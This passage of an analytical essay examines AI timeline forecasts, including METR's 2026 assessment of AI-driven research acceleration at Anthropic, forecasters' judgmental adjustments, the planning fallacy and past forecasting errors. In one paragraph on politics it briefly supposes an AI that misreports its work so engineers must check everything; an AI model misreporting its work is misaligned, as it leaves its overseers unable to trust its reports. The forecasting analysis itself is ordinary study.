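A much larger revision followed in the autumn. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

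The most concrete support for this comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI in research. Eighty percent of the gain from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used five days later.

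Their fastest model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, had put the chance of that much speed-up by November below 4%. The surprise bore directly on the feedback loop at the centre of the forecast, although one such event doesn't prove that the model is broken. The group kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and in those runs the median date for SAR was February 2027. Runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates, because they implied slower growth from then on. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. These results fed into the group's forecast of SAR in 2027. The group looked for the reason its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

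Shifting the August forecast a year later as a margin for caution would have made the surprise worse, because it would have ruled out a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Widening the forecast would have given that speed-up a higher probability. Of Kokotajlo's two changes in December 2025, the extra probability on early upheaval therefore looks better in hindsight than the extra year.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who moved their forecasts a long way in November were mostly making up for not having moved earlier. In a later post on his blog, thezvi, about the new forecasts, he puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under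 50%, so he expects slower progress over the coming year than the AI Futures Project does, even though the report surprised him less.

### How solid the new evidence is

Outsiders can't check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

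METR listed weaknesses of its own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. The most dramatic figure in the report came from staff members' own estimates that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

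The group's revision depends on a number near the middle of the range from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.24 times, which is within what Greenblatt had expected. If it's 3 times, with the same share due to AI, the AI-driven part is 2.6 times and even the November forecasts may be too slow.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts are too fast. Using new data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give AI, which is messier than a benchmark, he finds that the tasks AI can finish there are much shorter than forecasters assume. The length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than in AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend. Greenblatt had noticed a similar gap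 on companies' internal tasks, but he estimated it at a factor of two or three and didn't think the gap was growing quickly.

Naam and METR could both be right. AI may improve rapidly at tasks with clear answers and more slowly at ordinary work at OpenAI, and the tasks with clear answers may be enough to speed up research at Anthropic. The forecast date depends mainly on whether the remaining messy work holds back full automation. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

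### What the outcome will have to be

An adjustment improves a median forecast if the milestone arrives closer to the adjusted date than to the model's date.

| Adjustment | The adjusted median will be closer if the milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| Lifland, SC, April 2025 | after about September 2029 |
| FutureSearch, SC, 2025 | after about the end of 2032 |
| Lifland, AC, December 2025 | after about September 2031 |
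| Kokotajlo, AC, December 2025 | after about the end of 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, SAR, December 2025 | after about the end of 2030 |
| Lifland, TED-AI, January 2026 | before about October 2035 |

If SAR arrives in 2027, every adjustment in this table that moved a date later was a mistake. An AI that makes all human researchers unnecessary has to do their coding too, so the coding milestones should come no later than SAR. Lifland's April 2025 model would then have been at least a year too slow, and his adjusted forecast at least two and a half years too slow. Moving his TED-AI date earlier would almost certainly have made that forecast more accurate. If Naam is right and full automation takes until the mid-2030s, moving the coding and SAR dates later will have improved those forecasts.

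It is too early to tell which adjustments were right. Later dates looked right in December 2025 and earlier dates did in November 2026, because each time the forecasters judged their older forecasts against their newest one. That assessment could well change again before any of the milestones arrive.

The earliest forecast in the record to reach its date is Kokotajlo's 9% for "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, and he gave no test for whether that has happened. Other forecasts may never be properly tested. The group's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the leading companies to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they do slow down and SAR comes in 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast of 2027 would have been right without the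 slowdown.

### Where adjustments can be scored

Businesses have thousands of adjusted forecasts with known outcomes, which AI forecasters lack. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin, Michael Lawrence and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos collected more than 60,000 of them from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software forecast the demand for a product, and planners could then change the figure by hand, in principle to allow for exceptional circumstances such as a sales promotion. Since the companies soon learned the actual demand, the researchers could compare the software's error with the planners'.

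In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Relatively large changes tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism about sales.

Size may matter because people make big changes when they know something definite and small ones when they only feel that the number is slightly off. But having information isn't enough. In two experiments reported in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), Fildes, Goodwin and Dilek Önkal gave forecasters a statistical forecast, the average effect of past promotions and other information about the coming promotion. The other information distracted the forecasters from the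 average, and they misread much of it.

Later work found that the direction of an adjustment still affects its accuracy when the software is better. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (2022), by Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl, examines how retail planners changed demand forecasts from an AI system. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and usually more accurate.

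Even with so much data, whether adjustments help depends on how one measures error. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013), Andrey Davydenko and Fildes found that planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average by the measure they recommended, but reduced it by some traditional ones. Anyone who scores timeline forecasts will face the same problem. If a forecaster widens her distribution without moving her median, the median's error stays the same, but the probability she gave to what happened may change greatly.

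The finding about direction doesn't apply to AI forecasts. A planner who raises a sales forecast is predicting good news for the company. An early date for AI is good news to someone selling it but terrible news to Kokotajlo, who wrote in November that his new forecast left him "scared, sad, and angry". Neither direction is optimistic for everybody, so the supply-chain results aren't evidence that moving an AI forecast later is safer.

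The finding about size applies a little better to AI timelines if read as a finding about reasons. Lifland's change to TED-AI resembles a planner's allowance for a promotion, since he named two things the model omits and knew which way they would shift the forecast. A year added out of general caution is more like a planner's small adjustment. This is an analogy, not a measured result. The software in those companies could draw on a long sales history, whereas the AI Futures Project sets many of its model's parameters by intuition. An allowance for unknown mistakes makes more sense when the model is new and nobody has been able to check its forecasts against outcomes.

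Planners also find out within weeks or months whether a change helped, and can learn from it, while timeline forecasters may get one outcome per milestone in a career. It takes about 150 independent outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose adjustments help 60% of the time from one whose adjustments help half the time, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The published record has about a dozen entries from four sources. They all concern milestones on one path of technological progress, so together they will count as little more than one independent outcome.

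## Adjusting for what a model leaves out or gets wrong

Almost none of these adjustments can be checked against outcomes yet, so readers have to judge them by the reasons behind them. A forecaster may name a factor that the model omits, such as a shortage of training data, or say only that the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found. Readers can examine a named factor by asking how it would slow or speed up progress, and by how much. They can't do this for an unknown mistake, so adjusting a date for one requires a general belief about whether such mistakes tend to make forecasts too early or too late.

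### Factors a forecaster can name

Lifland's model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. If companies run out of good human-written material and AI-generated data is a poor substitute, progress slows and AC comes later. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland guesses that modelling this would lengthen his timeline a bit, though he allows that data could also hold progress back less than the model assumes. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that data, computing power, investment, hardware and energy can all keep growing on trend until 2030, which covers most of the wait until the model's median date for AC, late 2030. If Epoch is right, the allowance for a data shortage should be small, and unknown mistakes have to account for most of the year and a half that Lifland added.

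Automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy pushes the other way, and it acts mainly during takeoff. Factories take longer to build than software, but Lifland thinks a year might be long enough for them to make a substantial difference. How much they matter depends on how quickly software would improve without them. Suppose the first doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes time $d$, and each later doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

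$$d \times \frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

With $b = 0.7$, the figure in the AI 2027 model, ten doublings take only 3.2 times as long as the first. With $b = 1.2$, they take 26 times as long. If better research taste were the only thing driving progress, $b = 1.2$ would be Lifland's median case as of December 2025. In a fast takeoff, AI reaches superintelligence before new factories can contribute much, but a slow one leaves years in which automated factories could add computing power beyond the growth the model already includes. This fits Lifland's adjustments, which raised the chance of superintelligence within a year of AC only from 26% to 30% but changed the three-year figure much more.

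The time needed to retrain models slows takeoff, because a better training algorithm doesn't improve an AI's abilities until the company has trained a model with it. The group's model left out this step until August 2026, when the group began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, and anyone who had been adding a few months to its output for retraining no longer had a reason to.

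In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead suggests that problems with alignment (whether an AI does what its developers intend) and "epistemics" (roughly, whether its conclusions can be relied on) could hold back coding automation. Unreliability already limits how much AI helps engineers, so the measured trend in coding uplift partly reflects it. But if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, and skill can't substitute for it, uplift will fall below the trend.

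A made-up example shows how the bend could stay hidden. Suppose 10% of an engineer's original work consists of checks that she can't hand over to an AI she doesn't trust. She then can't work more than 10 times as fast, however fast the AI does everything else. At an uplift of 2x, Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026, the AI would be speeding up the other 90% of her work by a factor of 2.25, and the trend so far would not reveal the ceiling. She could not reach 20x, Kokotajlo's guess for the uplift at AC, until she trusted the AI with the checks.

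Halstead also lists factors that would make AC earlier. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If human-level taste is closer than the group had guessed, human-level coding probably is too. The forecasting model's assumptions about spending dated from December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more investment. So two of his named factors make AC earlier and one might make it later, yet he took ten percentage points off the chance of AC by January 2030. He must have done so mostly because of the remaining item in his list, "other unknown unknowns", and his feeling that the forecasting model was too confident.

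### Changing only the takeoff

A reason that concerns takeoff shouldn't move the date of coding automation. Halstead kept the two apart by editing the simulated takeoffs, using the caps and floors described earlier. His caps of two, five and ten years stand in for hardware automation, and the fourth option, no cap, allows for the possibility that it doesn't help. If $L$ is the length of takeoff from AC to TED-AI, the caps change its distribution to

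$$P_{\text{new}}(L>t) = P(L>t) \times P(\text{cap}>t)$$

Only half the caps are longer than five years, so the chance of a takeoff longer than that halves. The chance of one longer than ten years falls by three-quarters. Takeoffs of between six months and two years don't change. The six-month floor applies to a quarter of the runs, so it cuts the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter.

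This method lets readers compare each number with the reason for it. Halstead wrote that accounting for hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", but his caps only halve their probability. If the model had given them a 40% chance, they would still have a 20% chance after the adjustment. Either the caps are too loose or he was less sure about hardware than his wording suggests.

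He then weighted the runs so that their AC dates matched his adjusted forecast. Judging by the probabilities he published, runs with AC before 2030 count for about 14% less, runs with AC between 2030 and the end of 2034 keep roughly their old weight, and later runs count almost double. In the December 2025 version of the model, early AC tended to go with fast takeoff. If that still holds, giving late runs more weight also makes takeoff slower on average. Kokotajlo doubts the connection because, if AC takes a long time, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that he thinks takeoff could be extremely fast.

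### The argument from unknown mistakes

Lifland's main reason for moving AC later is an argument about mistakes in general. Written out, it has four steps:

1. The model contains mistakes that nobody has found.
2. Such mistakes mostly make progress look easier than it is.
3. So the forecaster should move the model's date later.
4. The move should shrink as people test the model.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code of the April 2025 model and found an example of how fragile such a model can be. In one version, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tried a starting value of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation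 still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended assuming an accelerating trend, but they agreed that titotal had found some errors and paid a $500 bounty.

The second step is harder to establish. These are some of the problems found in timeline models, and the direction each one pushed the forecast.

| Model | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Software research never got harder | Dates too early |
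| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Bug in the speed-up from AI before SC | Dates too early |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | No limit from computing power for experiments | Dates about a year too early |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | No time for retraining | Takeoff too fast |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Current progress treated as the work of humans alone | Dates too early |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Cause still unclear | AI's speed-up of research came too late |
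| Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Growth in computing power and algorithms set too low | Dates roughly ten years too late |

Cotra's 2020 forecast belongs with the last two rows. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her premises held up well, but her date now looks about twenty years too late.

People found the first five problems, which support Lifland, by examining the models. Data about actual progress exposed the others. The division isn't perfect, since AI's time horizon grew a little more slowly in 2025 than the group had expected. It arises partly because a careful reader can notice that a model lacks a necessary step, which makes progress look quicker, while a growth rate that is too low doesn't look like a mistake until the figures come in. People who think a famous forecast is too early also have more reason to search it for errors in that direction. A list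 of mistakes found by inspection will therefore exaggerate how often mistakes make progress look easy.

So I would accept the second step for missing steps, and not for mistakes in general.

### Why plans run late

The best independent support for moving dates later comes from research on how long projects take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans ran late. In a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted on average that they would finish their theses in 34 days, but they took 56.

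Hofstadter's law is a joking version of the same point: everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Douglas Hofstadter illustrated it in 1979 with an example from AI. People had once thought a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away.

Reference-class forecasting uses this experience to calculate a correction. The forecaster sets aside the details of her plan, collects similar completed projects, and adjusts her estimate based on their overruns. For example, the UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias draws on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects, and gives these percentages to add to a project's planned duration.

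| Type of project | Lowest addition | Highest addition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 10% | 54% |

A planner normally starts from the highest figure and reduces it as she deals with known causes of delay, such as a poor specification or an inexperienced contractor. An equipment project planned to take three years would start at 4.6 years. If she showed that she had dealt with the causes of half the expected overrun, the addition would fall to 27% and the estimate to 3.8 years. The stretch shrinks as evidence comes in, much as Lifland's fourth step requires, but the starting percentage comes from finished projects.

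Kokotajlo's extra year in December 2025 added 29% to his wait for AC. That falls inside the Treasury's range for equipment and development, but this doesn't justify the addition, because nobody has a collection of 50 completed attempts to automate coding. A forecaster who has to guess which row of the table AI resembles is still relying on her intuition. The choice of row matters a lot, since the highest addition for a standard building is less than a tenth of the highest for equipment.

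### Blockers and accelerants

A more basic objection to borrowing these percentages is that an AI forecast may not be a plan. Kokotajlo raised it in *AI Timelines*, a written debate with Cotra and Ege Erdil from November 2023. Kokotajlo's median wait for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law.

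Kokotajlo replied that the law describes the planning fallacy, which affects people who imagine a series of steps and add up the time, but not people who extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because projects run late. The trend already includes the delays that chip engineers met in the past. Kokotajlo did correct his short scenarios, which he thought were more like plans. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. But he saw no reason to add fifteen years to a forecast that came mostly from trends.

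In the comments, one reader noted that people were adding "fudge factors" to timelines for unknown unknowns, the things a forecaster doesn't know she is missing. Another answered that these should spread a forecast in both directions, because there are unknown accelerants as well as blockers, and that adding only late dates was "a huge mistake". In the first reader's experience of civil engineering and consumer products, surprises had mostly been blockers. But the reader admitted that surprises in computer chips and solar panels seemed evenly balanced, or even favourable, and asked why. The reply was that bridges and new products are exactly where the planning fallacy applies. On this view, people's forecasts of projects are biased, and the world doesn't contain more blockers than accelerants.

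I think the reply is mostly right, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, because a timeline model is part trend and part plan. The growth of the time horizon is a trend. The claim that a particular time horizon is enough for AC is more like a plan, since it depends on a list of the abilities full automation needs, which may be incomplete. The list might omit the ability to handle the messy work Naam describes, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. If so, the threshold is too low and the date too early.

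A takeoff forecast resembles a plan even more than a timeline forecast does, because no one has observed AI automating its own research from start to finish. Modellers have to build the process up from its parts, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines for this reason. Given the planning fallacy, forecasters should therefore allow more for delay in takeoff than in the wait for AC, yet the group's forecasters moved AC later and made takeoff faster. Lifland agreed that unknown mistakes probably make takeoff look too fast, but judged that hardware automation and the other factors he could name outweighed them.

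### What ignorance does to the median

As the earlier example showed, widening a forecast can lengthen the average wait without moving the median. Someone who thinks in averages will feel that her ignorance makes the date later. That is true of the average date, but she would be wrong to move her median because of it.

Cotra had a different reason for expecting delay. She argued that when a forecast is as short as four years, doubt about almost any detail makes a longer time more likely, because there is so little room for a shorter one. Another participant asked why the same wouldn't be true of twenty years. Cotra answered that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes to a whole society taking twenty years than taking four. That is a good argument against being confident in a four-year forecast that ignores history, but it has less force against a forecaster who has already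 given late dates a lot of probability for the same reason.

Erdil gave a reason, separate from the planning fallacy, to expect a model's unknown mistakes to make its dates too early. He thought there was a 50% chance that models like Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered, so he gave them half the weight in his forecast. If they did, his forecast would look much like Cotra's, but if they didn't, he expected a much longer wait because he saw no other clear path to the technology.

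Cotra objected that using more and more computing power was a very broad route, which could include building agents from language models, simulating evolution, and many things in between. She also thought past forecasters who focused on computing power had done better than those who waited for a brilliant insight. AI has since kept improving by this route, which supports her view. A forecaster in late 2026 who still gave a 50% weight to its being a dead end would need to explain why the success so far had changed their estimate so little.

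Erdil also pointed out that a forecaster who wants to be more uncertain about a date still has to choose a typical timescale and spread her probability around it, and that this choice largely determines the forecast. People who recommend widening tend to overlook this. When another participant asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years instead of 3 or 300, Erdil said that his median expressed the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one-third chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would exceed 175.

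Forecasters can put this kind of doubt almost entirely in the tail. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. It attributes the dates after 2045 largely to "residual uncertainty" about being fundamentally wrong. This seems to me better than adding a year to every date, because a fundamental error would probably mean a very different date.

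### When testing should shrink the margin

In December 2025, Lifland wrote that he would lengthen his forecast by less than in April, because the new model was "much more well-tested and well-considered" and so less likely to contain simple bugs. His adjustment shrank only slightly as a share of the predicted wait, and part of it was now for data bottlenecks.

A model can be tested by reviewing it or by comparing it with events. If more people read the code and check the assumptions, they will find bugs and missing steps, the mistakes most likely to make progress look too easy. Lifland is right that this should reduce a margin for delay. Comparing the model with events can show that it is wrong in either direction. The group's model failed this second test in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

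A failure like that is a reason to trust the model less, but it hardly justifies continuing to add time. Until the group knows what went wrong, the more natural response is to widen the forecast around a date that reflects the new evidence.

Unknown blockers remain a concern. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the material Anthropic removed from METR's report included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thoroughly METR tested for mistakes that would make progress look easier than it is.

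### Judgment before and after the calculation

In critiquing the April 2025 forecast, titotal wrote thousands of words about the model and almost none about the all-things-considered forecast. The write-up described that forecast as a subjective adjustment for things like geopolitics and the economy, and titotal could find no further information about it. The complaint was fair, because readers could not learn from the code why the final date differed from the model's output.

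In his reply, Lifland defended a different use of intuitive adjustment. One of the model's inputs was the date when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores and then adjusted the resulting date by judgment. While titotal would have used the date from the curve, Lifland was "strongly in favor" of letting forecasters correct such estimates for things the data left out. He thought simple extrapolation alone could not forecast these milestones.

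A forecaster can reasonably use judgment both to choose parameters and to adjust the output, but one who chooses cautious parameters and then adds a year to the output may be counting the same suspicion twice. One commenter suspected that the forecasters had tuned the model's many free parameters until its output matched what they already believed. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but had probably done so to some extent, and that the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's minds.

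The group has since become more open about both. In December 2025 it published a list of the adjustments each forecaster had considered. In August 2026 it reported that the forecasters had tried to choose their parameters without looking at the results, but that Lifland had looked at the output of the simple uplift formula before setting his. Readers can now at least guess where double counting is most likely.

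### Leaving politics out

In August 2026 the group decided to forecast the fastest technically feasible course, which removed political delay from the adjustment. Before that, forecasters had treated political delay very differently. In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo admitted to assuming that governments and companies would not slow AI by more than a year. Cotra included regulation in a long tail of reasons why important technologies move slowly. Erdil thought less about particular causes of delay than about how many he might be missing.

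A forecast that excludes a slowdown holds only if there is no slowdown. To forecast when the milestone will arrive, a reader has to combine it with a forecast that assumes a slowdown, weighting each by the probability of its scenario.

The lognormal example used earlier has a median of 4 years. Adding a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays everything by two years moves the median for actual arrival to about 4.7 years. The extra eight months have nothing to do with AI's technical difficulty, and people who agree completely about the technology may disagree about whether to add them.

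The group made the change because it considered a forecast of technical progress more informative than one that also includes a guess about how strongly governments will react. Such a forecast is also more useful to a government deciding whether to react. If the date already allowed for a slowdown, officials might think they had enough time and decide not to bring about the slowdown that the date assumed.

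The condition isn't entirely clear, however. The August wording was that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November wording was that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips would violate the August condition but not the November one, since nobody would have started the war to slow AI. The same is true of a collapse in investment, which Epoch AI lists among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below trend. FutureSearch's extra year covered both war and regulation, so a forecaster who adopted the November wording would still have to keep the part for war.

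Whether the forecast should count a delay caused by distrust of AI depends on the reason for the distrust. If engineers have to check everything an AI does because it misreports its work, the delay is technical and belongs in the forecast. The forecast leaves out deliberate delays, such as when an AI works well but the company waits because it fears what the AI might do next.

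## Correcting for past forecasting errors

A forecaster can also adjust her dates without knowing what her model leaves out. If past forecasts repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, she can move her dates earlier to compensate, even if nobody has explained the errors. The record since 2021 supports this adjustment, but only for some forecasters and some kinds of forecast.

### Forecasts that were too slow

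The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions of when the first general AI will arrive. In 2021 the combined date was 2049. It moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Two years without general AI would by themselves have moved the date slightly later, so whatever changed the users' minds moved it earlier by more than sixteen years.

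The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated both the cost of the largest training runs and what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY a set of questions about long texts.

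| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could have caused all four. The joint probability could then be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups still missed badly, but their errors would then be closer to one mistake than to four.

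Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored newer forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that most of them, including his own, were also too slow. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month.

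| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (very hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
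| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row expected the result to take almost thirty years, but it took 21 months. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

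He traces his early mistakes to two causes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the usual growth curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

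*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That cut the remaining wait by almost two-thirds, counting to the middle of each year. The AI Futures Project had also made a large revision earlier that month. Two groups that read the same news may move together, so Sentinel's revision adds less support than it would if it came from separate evidence.

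### Accurate forecasts, and some that were too fast

Other people forecast some results from the same period well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who forecast around the start of 2025 where AI would be at the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were much too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%, and on AI companies' revenue, where they expected $16 billion and the total was $30.4 billion. They were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%.

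In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. The median respondent had correctly expected a higher score by the end of 2025. Half of those respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually ready to believe in fast progress. Correcting their FrontierMath forecast based on the errors of superforecasters or of AI researchers in general would have made it worse.

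AI company leaders erred the other way. Todd found that things they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had expected.

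Simply extending the current trend beat the individual forecasters in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, Todd's account of his own mistakes also suggests that he would have done better by following the recent trend than by forecasting below it. A forecaster whose model already extends that trend hasn't made this mistake, so she would be overcorrecting if she took off another year because "forecasts are always too slow".

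Forecasting a test score also differs from forecasting a date for AC. In the 2025 survey, people with early dates for human-level AI predicted the year's results about as accurately as people with late ones. Lifland and Ege Erdil can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades, because they disagree about how much one can infer from a score about AI's ability to do real work. A forecaster who underestimated MATH scores therefore has good reason to raise their next benchmark forecast, but weaker reason to move their AC date earlier.

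### Revising now what one expects to revise later

The more general argument for moving earlier is that a forecaster who can foresee a revision should make it at once, the same rule that counted against part of Kokotajlo's extra year. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that each impressive new model alarmed people who, if asked beforehand, would have said they expected a model that good.

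Let $A$ be the event that the milestone arrives by some fixed date, such as the end of 2028, and let $e$ stand for each thing the forecaster might learn in the next six months. Then

$$P(A) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e)$$

Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she gives AC a 15% chance by the end of 2028. She thinks there's a 30% chance that the next measurements of AI progress will beat expectations again. If they do, she would say 40%, and if they don't, she would say 10%. The average is $0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 19\%$, so she should say 19% now. This correction is four points, much less than the 25-point jump she would make if the measurements did beat expectations.

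The rule allows a forecaster to predict which way her estimate will probably move. Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She has a 99% chance of becoming certain she was right and a 1% chance of her confidence falling to zero, so the expected change is zero. People should usually expect to become more confident of what they already think likely. Someone who gives early arrival a low probability should therefore expect that probability to fall most of the time. If it keeps rising, she has reason to doubt her method.

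The rule also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. The chance that her probability will ever grow by a factor of $x$ is at most $1/x$, because otherwise the average of her possible future probabilities would exceed her current one. Anyone who gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance should have been at least 95% sure that their probability would never reach 50%.

This limit makes the Metaculus record look less damning. Suppose that in 2021, when their combined date was 2049, users gave general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2033. By 2023 their combined date had moved to 2033, so they gave it a 50% chance. A reasonable forecaster starting at 20% could have up to a 40% chance of making a rise that large. A single sixteen-year fall in the date is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the case against the forecasters depends more on the benchmark results.

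The argument assumes that the later belief will be better than the present one. Carlsmith gives the example of a person afraid of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now. Likewise, a forecaster who tends to overreact in the week after a new model comes out shouldn't adopt that week's dates in advance.

### Why the rule does not apply to medians

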